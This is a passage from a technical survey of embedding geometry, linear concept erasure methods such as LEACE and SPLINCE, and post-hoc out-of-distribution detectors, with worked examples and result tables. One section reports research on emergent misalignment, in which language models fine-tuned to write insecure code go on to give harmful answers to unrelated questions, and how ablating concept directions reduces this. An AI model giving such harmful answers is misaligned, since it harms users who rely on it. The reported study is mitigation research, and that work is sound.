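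Anisotropy might help here because of neural collapse. When two classes collapse fully, all the variance lies along one line, so an excellent two-class classifier can have extremely anisotropic embeddings. Such embeddings may lack the detail that other tasks need. Rudman and Eickhoff measured performance on the tasks used for fine-tuning, so their result doesn't conflict with Chou and colleagues' finding that networks with low-dimensional embeddings transferred worse to new classes.

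Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, looked for a general relation between even spread and performance. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding layers, and varied batch size, weight decay, learning rate and the amount of text. Their main measure was the effective rank of the head's weight matrix:

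effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Here p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, and values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6. They divide the rank by its largest possible value.

Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, with many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with almost the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Increasing the batch size consistently raised effective rank, but the loss first fell and then rose. The link between rank and performance may therefore come largely from training settings that affect both. Measures of the final-layer embeddings didn't reliably predict performance either.

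Researchers had previously attributed the decline of some small models late in training to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model whose effective rank became very low without any such decline, so low rank alone can't be the cause. Low rank did matter when they stored the weights at lower precision. Their smallest models, which had good losses despite extremely low rank, then lost much of that performance.

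These results are correlational, and the models are tiny by current standards. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't whiten anything, so they can't rule out that whitening helps retrieval. Their results are still good reason not to treat an even spread as a goal in itself or as a substitute for measuring performance.

### Familiar data and real shifts

Most of the reported gains are on familiar data. The main comparison in *Fusion Embedding* uses captions from AudioCaps, which also supplied training data. *REZE* estimated and tested each whitening on the same target task. Kulkarni and colleagues, however, tested a shift from general text to programming languages. They found that loss on the new text increased almost linearly with loss on familiar text, regardless of effective rank. Miller and colleagues found a similar trend for images.

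Centring should fix a shift that adds the same amount to every embedding. Suppose two equally common classes lie at 1 and −1 with the boundary at 0, and a new camera adds 1.5 to every embedding. The negative class moves to 0.5, and the head misclassifies it. Subtracting the mean of the new camera's images, 1.5, restores both classes, whereas subtracting the old mean, 0, would change nothing. The user needs images from the new camera but no labels. But if 90% of those images belong to the positive class, their mean is 2.3, and centring moves the classes to 0.2 and −1.8, which leaves the positive class much too close to the boundary.

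Tonmoy and colleagues matched sounds to images, although the audio part of their system had trained only on pairs of sounds and captions. Recall at 10 was 0.397 with raw embeddings, 0.402 with whitening and 0.418 when they centred each type of data on its own mean. With 696 clips, the gain from centring is about 15 more correct matches, so it could easily be chance. They also tested the system on Clotho, a caption collection it had not trained on, but compared versions with and without whitening only on AudioCaps.

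## Removing a chosen attribute from embeddings

A spurious attribute is a property that predicts the label in training but may not do so later. One example is the water behind a waterbird in a photo. Another is the way a hospital stains its tissue slides, if that hospital treats most of the cancer patients in the training set. The topic of a text can mislead a language model in a similar way. A user who can name the attribute and has labels for it can try to remove it from the embeddings after training.

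An attribute that predicts the label is hard to remove without losing accuracy because the two share information. Suppose a label Y and an attribute Z are each equally often +1 and −1, they agree in 90% of training images, and the embedding x is (Y, Z). The ideal edit for classifying Y would delete the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged. But Y alone predicts Z correctly 90% of the time, so a method that makes Z unpredictable from the embedding must also damage the first coordinate.

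### Iterative null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It then removes each embedding's component along the classifier's weight vector w:

new x = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

It trains another classifier on what remains, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. In the example, the first round deletes the second coordinate, which is the ideal result. The next classifier predicts Z from Y, so the second round deletes the first coordinate and nothing is left.

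The paper *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and compared the two on BERT. The task was to erase information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the model's activations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

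### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is based on the result that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at the attribute if and only if the embeddings have the same mean for every value of the attribute.

If the mean embedding is the same for every value of the attribute, a linear predictor of the attribute does no better than one that gives every input the same output. The predictor's average output for a group of inputs with the same attribute value depends only on the group's mean embedding, so equal means give every group the same average output. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing all the outputs in a group by their average never raises the group's average loss. The group means are equal exactly when every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute.

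The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the mean embedding, W is a whitening matrix and W⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the attribute. LEACE thus whitens the embedding, finds the part that correlates with the attribute, reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it. For an attribute with two values, this simplifies to

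r(x) = x − s · Ẑ / Var(Ẑ)

where s contains the covariance of each entry with Z, and Ẑ = sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) is the best linear estimate of Z from the embedding, apart from a constant. The user needs attribute labels to fit the formula but not to apply it to new images.

In the example, s is (0.8, 1) and the estimate Ẑ equals Z, which has a variance of 1. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.8Z from the first coordinate and Z from the second, which gives (Y − 0.8Z, 0).

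Of the many linear maps that make the means equal, LEACE moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance, for every distance that comes from an inner product. In the example, the mean squared movement is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. It would be 1.78 for a perpendicular projection that removes the direction s, which some earlier methods use. Deleting only the second coordinate would reduce it to 1 but leave the means unequal. LEACE's edit is therefore the smallest that makes the means equal, though not necessarily the least harmful to the task.

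### What remains readable

Non-linear classifiers can often still recover the attribute. In the example, Y − 0.8Z equals 0.2 or −1.8 when Z is +1, and −0.2 or 1.8 when Z is −1. Both groups have a mean of zero, but the four values identify Z exactly. Even a threshold at zero gets Z right 90% of the time, because Y − 0.8Z has the same sign as Y. The theorem allows this because it concerns convex losses, not accuracy.

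In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On new images, linear classifiers detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 54% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They did slightly better than chance because LEACE equalises the means only on the data used to fit it. Small neural networks reached 86% to 90%.

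*LEACE* conjectures that no edit can prevent every non-linear model from recovering the attribute without ruining the embedding, unless the edit's designer knows in detail how the data were generated. This matters a great deal for privacy, but less for a system that uses the embedding only through a linear head.

### The cost of correlation

Erasure also changes how easily a head can predict the label. LEACE moves the two groups in which Y and Z agree, which contain 90% of the images, from +1 and −1 on the first coordinate to +0.2 and −0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4, while the gap between the two minority groups grows from 2 to 3.6.

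Without noise, the sign of the first coordinate still gives the right label every time. Now suppose that this coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which doesn't change the LEACE formula. The best head for the training distribution then has these accuracies:

| | Majority groups | Minority groups | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99% | 93% | 99% |
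| After LEACE | 66% | 100% | 69% |

The minority groups gain seven points, but the majority groups lose so much that they become the worst-performing groups. Erasure can therefore help the images it was meant to help and still lower both held-out and worst-group accuracy.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, found this pattern in real networks. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which they set the strength of the correlation between label and attribute. In CelebA, the label was whether a person had blond hair and the attribute was the person's sex. They then edited the embeddings, trained a new linear head and tested it on images in which the two were uncorrelated.

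The next table gives results, in per cent, for 90% agreement. The held-out figures are estimates, made by reweighting the published group accuracies to a training mix with 45% of images in each majority group and 5% in each minority group. JSE (joint subspace estimation) is the method Holstege and colleagues propose.

| Method | Waterbirds, held-out | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, held-out | CelebA, worst group |
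|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 93.2 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 55.3 |
| INLP | 77.3 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 57.4 |
| LEACE | 72.2 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 90.2 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 74.4 |

On the Waterbirds dataset, LEACE raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 95.4%. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98.4% to 61.1%, so the best group became the worst, as in the example. When label and attribute were uncorrelated in training, worst-group accuracy was between 87% and 88% with every method in the table, so the correlation caused the damage, not the projection itself.

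JSE looks for label and attribute directions together. It trains a linear classifier for each, keeps their weight vectors perpendicular, and repeats this to find further directions. A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the attribute better than chance and better than it predicts the label. In the example, only the second coordinate meets both conditions, so JSE would make the ideal edit by removing it and keeping the first.

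The drawback is that Z remains predictable from Y, though this hardly matters to someone who wants a more robust classifier. However, JSE assumes that label and attribute occupy perpendicular directions, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that the two overlap in BERT's embeddings. In their test on sentence pairs, the task was to spot a contradiction, and two exclamation marks were the misleading cue. At 90% agreement between cue and label, the lowest group accuracy was about 52% without erasure, 63% with JSE and 68% with LEACE.

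LEACE can also remove an attribute with only a small loss of accuracy. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, which a linear head then used to predict the person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of men and women identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Making the mean embeddings of the two groups equal constrains the head's average output but not its error rates, which may be why so much of the gap returned.

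### Protecting the label

SPLINCE keeps the LEACE condition and adds a second one. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, require the edit P to satisfy

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

where Σ_xz and Σ_xy are the covariances of the embedding with the attribute and with the label. Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLINCE is the one that moves the embeddings least.

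In the example, SPLINCE turns (Y, Z) into

(Y − 0.8Z)/0.36 × (1, 0.8)

The covariance with Y is now the same as before. But the new embedding is just the LEACE embedding, Y − 0.8Z, scaled up, so a head with unconstrained weights will get the same accuracy from either.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that whenever two projections remove the same directions, a linear head refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one, provided the loss has a unique minimum. When He and colleagues later compared SPLINCE and LEACE on chest X-rays with refitted linear classifiers, the results differed by at most 0.9 points.

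SPLINCE can still help when the head's weights are penalised, because it leaves the label signal large enough to use with small weights. In that setting, it beat LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy on biographies and on toxic comments in three languages. Its advantage grew as the label and attribute became more correlated.

Removing an attribute can also help when the head stays frozen, as is usual for language models. In one experiment, the aim was to stop Llama models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes about professions while keeping factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a word's score rises by one unit.

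| Model | Cue | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual cue. In Llama 2, SPLINCE made that cue considerably stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

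He and colleagues change the condition instead. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalizes the attribute groups' means only among images with the same label. In the example, it gives (Y, 0.8Y), which leaves the label fully intact and makes Z predictable only through Y. They prove that if the label and attribute are associated and the embedding still carries a linear signal about the label, the attribute groups can have equal means overall or within each label, but not both.

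The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 90.7 | 73.1 | 86.5 |
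| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 91.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 87.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the performance loss that LEACE caused for the linear probe, and it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE mainly reduced the probe's performance on treated patients. Its AUROC for distinguishing them from people with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 94.9% to 61.4%.

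This is only one label-attribute pair, and few images show a tube without a pneumothorax. Across the 85 CelebA pairs, most of which are weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Retraining the head instead

Last-layer retraining replaces the classifier head and keeps the embeddings fixed. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) trains a network normally, then fits a new head on a small set of images in which the attribute doesn't predict the label. In a common version, described in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), this set is held out from training and contains the same number of images from each group.

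In the noisy example, a head trained on balanced data would use only the first coordinate, and its accuracy would be 97.7% in every group. Worst-group accuracy would rise by five percentage points and held-out accuracy would fall by one, a much better tradeoff than with LEACE.

Results on real images are similarly good. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell only slightly. In a set of skin photographs, where patches tend to appear beside benign lesions, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly and overall accuracy fell slightly.

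These gains imply that the original embeddings already contained enough information about the bird or the lesion, and that much of the error came from how the head weighted it. Retraining the head leaves background information in the embeddings, where it would still affect a nearest-neighbour classifier or a distance-based detector. It also can't restore information that the network never encoded.

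The comparison weakens the case for using erasure to improve worst-group accuracy. Balanced data would also make LEACE harmless, because without the correlation it would delete only the second coordinate in the example. But anyone with such data can just retrain the head. Erasure is more clearly useful when many people will train their own heads on shared embeddings, or when the attribute is sensitive.

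### Hospital signatures in pathology

Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn images of tissue into embeddings for many later tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that all strongly encoded the hospital or laboratory an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten. Errors in classifying cancer tended to come from images of other classes from the same centre.

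A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed in 2025. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). Its robustness index measures how far biology, rather than the medical centre, determines which embeddings are neighbours. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the 20 models in the study by Kömen and colleagues scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). In the same study, standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between centres didn't eliminate the drops in performance across centres.

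ComBat, a standard correction of this kind, estimates how each centre shifts and rescales the embedding entries, then removes those effects. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested it on whole-slide classification when the centre was correlated with the label. The test covered 48 configurations, combining six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of pooling a slide's embeddings. A combined measure of accuracy and robustness fell in 34 configurations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The configurations share models and datasets, so they are not 48 independent tests, but the results show no sign of a general benefit.

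This can happen in the two-coordinate example if Z is the hospital and Y is the diagnosis. The average of Y is 0.8 at one hospital and −0.8 at the other, so subtracting each hospital's mean leaves (Y − 0.8Z, 0), the same result LEACE produces. ComBat is designed to preserve biological variation, but that is hard when diagnosis and hospital are strongly correlated.

Mean subtraction can also make an attribute easier to detect. He and colleagues subtracted the average difference between embeddings of X-rays with and without a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network then detected the tube with an AUROC 7 to 14 points higher than with the original embeddings.

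Changing the network itself looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every tested model's robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366, and that scores tended towards about 0.9. The share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own class changed comparatively little. But the index describes the embeddings, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that diagnoses would improve at a new hospital.

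### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

All these methods fail if the attribute agrees with the label in every training example. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE would then produce Y − Z, which is always zero, and no balanced subset would exist for retraining the head. Distinguishing the two directions would require information other than the labels.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) applies Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) to large language models. The researchers use human judgement to identify directions in the model's internal activations that represent unwanted concepts. They project those directions out during fine-tuning, which alters both the activations and the gradients. After fine-tuning, they remove the projection and run the model as normal. The idea is that a model that can't use a concept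 while learning a task will learn to do the task another way.

Candidate directions come from two tools. One is principal component analysis of the difference in activations between an ordinarily fine-tuned model and the original. The other is a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A researcher then reads the texts that score highest on each candidate and decides which candidates to remove. These texts come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts, so the method needs no examples from the unfamiliar test.

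The main test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the removed directions were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Removing directions found with principal component analysis reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and sixfold for a Mistral model with 24 billion.

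The models still learned their training task, writing insecure code. The conference abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers without worse performance on the training distribution. Slower learning alone does not seem to explain the reduction, because kh4dien and colleagues found that CAFT models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on less insecure code, at the same level of code vulnerability. Directions chosen by a researcher also worked better than random ones or the largest ones.

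They also tested cues that were present throughout the training data but reversed in the test data. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in training the person's profession always pointed to the same answer. In others, the model saw two questions at once and had to learn to ignore one. Accuracy on the reversed data sometimes rose from near 0% to near 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components here, the opposite of the result for misalignment, so the better tool depends on the task.

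CAFT failed on a task that required the model to distinguish questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for these related concepts. Interpreting directions takes a lot of manual work, and automated interpretation is not yet as good as manual interpretation. If the projection misses part of a concept, the model could still learn to use it. Even a perfect projection only rules out one wrong solution, and the model may learn another that nobody anticipated. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better where such examples are available.

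## Altering activations to detect unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ImageNet picks one of its 1,000 classes even when the photograph shows something else. A detector can flag such an image for a person to check. Many detectors do this without retraining the classifier, by altering a copy of the finished embedding and computing a score from it.

### Two read-outs from one embedding

The classification head predicts the class from the original embedding z. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the detector transforms a copy of z, for example by clipping or whitening, then computes a score from the copy and compares it with a threshold. Held-out accuracy can't change because the head still receives the original z.

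The model still makes the same mistakes when detection improves, so its shifted-input accuracy, transfer accuracy and worst-group accuracy do not change.

A detector can only change which of the network's answers the system gives. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are familiar, the network gets 76% of those right, and the other 100 belong to none of its classes. Without a detector, 68.4% of the system's answers are right. Suppose a detector then accepts 95% of the familiar images and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, and rejects right and wrong answers on familiar images equally often. The system now gives 895 answers, of which about 650, or 73%, are right, and withholds about 34 correct ones.

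Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer a single pipeline, in which the altered embedding gives both the class and the score, to a parallel set-up, which they consider cumbersome. This objection is fair when the alteration comes early in the network, because the later layers then have to run twice. If the alteration comes after the last embedding, only the head runs twice, which for ResNet-50 adds about 2 million multiplications to the about 4 billion needed for the whole network.

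### The energy score

Most of these methods alter the activations (the individual entries of the embedding), pass them through the head and compute the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 2.41. Adding 3 to each logit raises the score to 5.41 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, while the largest softmax probability depends on it only partly. This helps to detect unfamiliar images if the network responds more strongly to images like its training images, as many networks do.

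### ReAct, ASH and SCALE

*ReAct* (2021) replaces every activation above a limit c with c. The limit is set from familiar data, for instance at the value that 90% of familiar activations fall below. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the average activation on familiar images is nearly the same for every unit in the last layer of a ResNet-50, while on unfamiliar images it varies much more between units and has sharp positive peaks. Suppose a familiar image has activations 1, 1, 1 and 1, an unfamiliar one has 4, 0, 0 and 0, and a class has a weight of 1 on each unit. Both images get a logit of 4 for that class. With c = 1.5, the familiar image's logit stays at 4 and the unfamiliar image's logit falls to 1.5.

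ASH, the method of Djurisic and colleagues, removes small activations instead. It sets a chosen percentage of each image's activations to zero, starting with the smallest. In the version called ASH-S, it then multiplies the rest by

exp(sum of all activations / sum of the kept activations)

If the activations are 4, 3, 1 and 0.5, keeping the top half and multiplying it by exp(8.5/7), or about 3.4, gives 13.5, 10.1, 0 and 0. The method needs no statistics from the training data.

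SCALE uses the same factor but keeps every activation, so the result is 13.5, 10.1, 3.4 and 1.7. Xu, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), after analysing why ASH works. The factor is larger when the activations are more even. Activations of 2.5, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6 have the same total as before but get a factor of exp(8.5/4.9), or about 5.7. If foreign images have less even activations than familiar ones, their logits grow less, and the gap between the energy scores widens.

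Xu and colleagues found that removing more activations without rescaling steadily lowered AUROC. Rescaling without removal raised AUROC until the calculation of the scaling factor excluded about 85% of activations. Djurisic and colleagues, however, found that removing 60% of activations without rescaling raised AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. The two papers use different unfamiliar images in their main experiments, which may explain the disagreement.

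In another test, Djurisic and colleagues removed 65% of activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. AUROC was 90.8%, still higher than with unaltered activations. Much of the useful signal must therefore lie in which units are most active rather than in their exact values.

### When the altered copy also classifies

When a single pipeline both classifies inputs and detects unfamiliar ones, ReAct and ASH can change the predicted class. Djurisic and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 with 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 76.01% after ASH-S removed 65% of activations, 74.98% after it removed 90% and about 65% after it removed 99%. ReAct lowered accuracy to 73.75%. Xu and colleagues report a smaller loss for ReAct, from 76.18% to 75.58%, perhaps because they used a different limit on activations.

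SCALE multiplies the whole embedding by one positive factor s, so the logits become sWz + b. As with scaling to length 1, this can change the ranking of the classes only if the constants in b are not all zero. Suppose Wz is 2 for one class and 1 for another, and their constants are 0 and 1.5. Without scaling, the logits are 2 and 2.5, so the second class ranks higher. With s = 3.4, they become 6.8 and 4.9, so the first class ranks higher.

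Xu and colleagues say that SCALE is guaranteed to leave accuracy unchanged, but their formula includes the constants b, so the guarantee doesn't hold for heads in general. The accuracy they report is unchanged to two decimals, at 76.18%, so the constants probably matter little in that network.

A single pipeline also distorts the model's confidence. For example, multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 3.4 raises the largest softmax probability from 0.67 to 0.97 without making the prediction any more likely to be right.

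Altering earlier layers is much riskier. When Djurisic and colleagues removed 90% of activations in the third of ResNet-50's four blocks, accuracy was about 75%. Adding the rescaling step there reduced it to 5%.

### Mahalanobis distance

Another family of detectors measures how far the embedding lies from the nearest class mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

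where μ_c is the class mean and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, averaged over all classes. The detection score is minus the smallest d_c. Multiplying every embedding by Σ_W^(−1/2) and then taking the ordinary squared distance gives the same number, so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening by the within-class covariance.

Whitening by the total covariance can shrink the gap between class means, and using the within-class covariance avoids this problem. In the earlier example with class means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), whitening by the total covariance shrank the gap from 6 to 1.9. The within-class variance in that example is 1 in every direction, so whitening by the within-class covariance leaves the gap at 6.

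The method works best if every class has the same covariance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that many networks badly violate this condition, largely because embedding lengths vary too much within and between classes. Suppose class A has embeddings of length 20 with a sideways standard deviation of 2, and class B has embeddings of length 5 with a sideways standard deviation of 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation is about 1.46. An image from outside both classes that lies 1.5 units sideways from class B's mean is three of class B's standard deviations away, but only about one shared standard deviation, so it looks familiar.

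Mahalanobis++ scales every embedding to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. In the example, both classes then have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1, and the foreign image lies about 0.3 from the mean of class B, which is again about three standard deviations.

In a SwinV2-B transformer, images with short embeddings got familiar-looking scores whether or not they were familiar. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 cut the share of unfamiliar images that the model wrongly accepted as familiar from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a cleaned set of images from classes outside ImageNet. Very simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, tend to produce short embeddings. SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 tests with such images before scaling and none afterwards.

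Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet networks on the same five foreign collections, two near-OOD and three far-OOD. Scaling lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. One ResNet-50, trained with a supervised contrastive loss, fell from 95.5% to 44.5% and accounts for about a seventh of that gain. On NINCO alone, average FPR95 fell by 10.9 points. Three networks got worse, including two vision transformers whose embedding lengths were already regular. Scaling also discards embedding length, which can help identify foreign images in some networks.

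### MahaVar

Mahalanobis++ considers only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that a familiar image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while a foreign image has more similar distances to all of them. They add a term for this:

score = −min_c d_c + α · (variance of d_c across classes)

Suppose a familiar image has squared distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10 to four classes, and an unfamiliar image has 2, 4, 4 and 4. Mahalanobis++ gives both the same score because their smallest distances are equal. The variances are 12 and 0.75, so adding the variance multiplied by α = 0.1 changes the scores from −2 to −0.8 and about −1.9. The variance is useful only as an addition, since it gave an average AUROC of just 59.9% on ImageNet when used alone.

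Kim and Yoon explain the pattern with neural collapse. If the class means form a full simplex frame and the embeddings are centred with length 1, the variance of the ordinary squared distances is proportional to the share of the embedding's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. Embeddings of familiar inputs should lie mostly inside that space, while those of unfamiliar inputs may lie partly outside it.

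A full simplex frame for ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions, but the embedding of ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768, so the class means can't form one. The class means may also span all 768 dimensions, in which case embeddings of unfamiliar inputs couldn't lie outside that span.

Kim and Yoon found that the variance term raised average AUROC by only 0.30 points for ViT-B, compared with 1.19 for ResNet-50 (2,048 dimensions) and 1.20 for the transformer Swin-B (1,024 dimensions). This only partly fits the explanation, because Swin-B gained as much as ResNet-50 even though its class means could leave as few as 25 dimensions free, compared with more than 1,000 for ResNet-50.

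### Results under one protocol

Kim and Yoon also ran 17 detectors on the same networks, following the OpenOOD protocol. The table gives AUROC in per cent for eight of them. Near-OOD is the average over SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. Far-OOD is the average over iNaturalist (mostly plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other two networks are transformers.

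| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Swin-B, near | Swin-B, far | ViT-B, near | ViT-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 76.1 | 85.3 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Energy | 76.0 | 89.5 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 62.6 | 79.0 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 74.4 | 86.7 | 69.3 | 85.6 |
| ASH-S | 79.5 | 96.5 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 28.6 | 18.7 |
| SCALE | 81.3 | 96.5 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 75.0 |
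| Mahalanobis | 54.9 | 74.3 | 79.9 | 91.9 | 78.9 | 92.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7 | 95.3 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 79.9 | 93.3 |
| MahaVar | 76.6 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 93.5 |

SCALE is the best of these on ResNet-50. On both transformers, however, it does worse than the plain softmax score, and ASH-S does far worse than guessing. Part of the reason may be that ResNet-50's activations are never negative, while the transformers' can be. For activations of 4, 3, −3 and −3.5, the positive values add up to 7 but the total is only 0.5, so the factor is exp(0.5/7), or about 1.07, and no longer measures how even the activations are. ASH-S also sets the negative activations to zero, although the head relies on them.

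Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar perform well on all three networks, though on near-OOD images with ResNet-50 they perform only about as well as the plain softmax score. Near-OOD detection remains difficult for every method, and the highest score in the table is 83.0%.

A detector's performance depends on how the network was trained as well as on the type of network. Müller and Hein tested a different ResNet-50, with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.9%. On the same five foreign collections, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 80.3% with their network and 39.6% with the one Kim and Yoon used. Scaling embeddings to length 1 before computing Mahalanobis distance raised FPR95 slightly in Müller and Hein's network, from 49.5% to 52.0%, but nearly halved it in Kim and Yoon's, from 83.9% to 45.1%. A user should therefore test a detector on the network it will run with.

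Kim and Yoon tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and averaged the results over near and far data. SCALE lowered the average AUROC from the energy score's 90.1% to 86.6%. MahaVar reached 91.1%, and a nearest-neighbour detector reached 91.8%. On the house numbers of SVHN, adding the variance term lowered AUROC from 90.2% to 85.2%.

### Settings chosen with and without foreign images

Kim and Yoon chose each method's settings by its AUROC on a validation set that includes foreign images. For ImageNet, those images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. This favours methods with a setting to tune, such as MahaVar, over Mahalanobis++, which has none. But MahaVar's average gains were larger on SSB-hard, NINCO and iNaturalist than on OpenImage-O, so tuning to OpenImage-O can't explain all of them.

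Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) chose the settings for *DAVIS* without using any foreign images. DAVIS changes an earlier step, where convolutional networks and Swin-B average a small grid of values for each unit to get one entry of the embedding. Grids of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both average 1, but their standard deviations are 1.7 and 0 and their maxima are 4 and 1. One version of DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, and the other uses the maximum instead of the average. Almost any detector can use the result, while the classification head still receives the original average.

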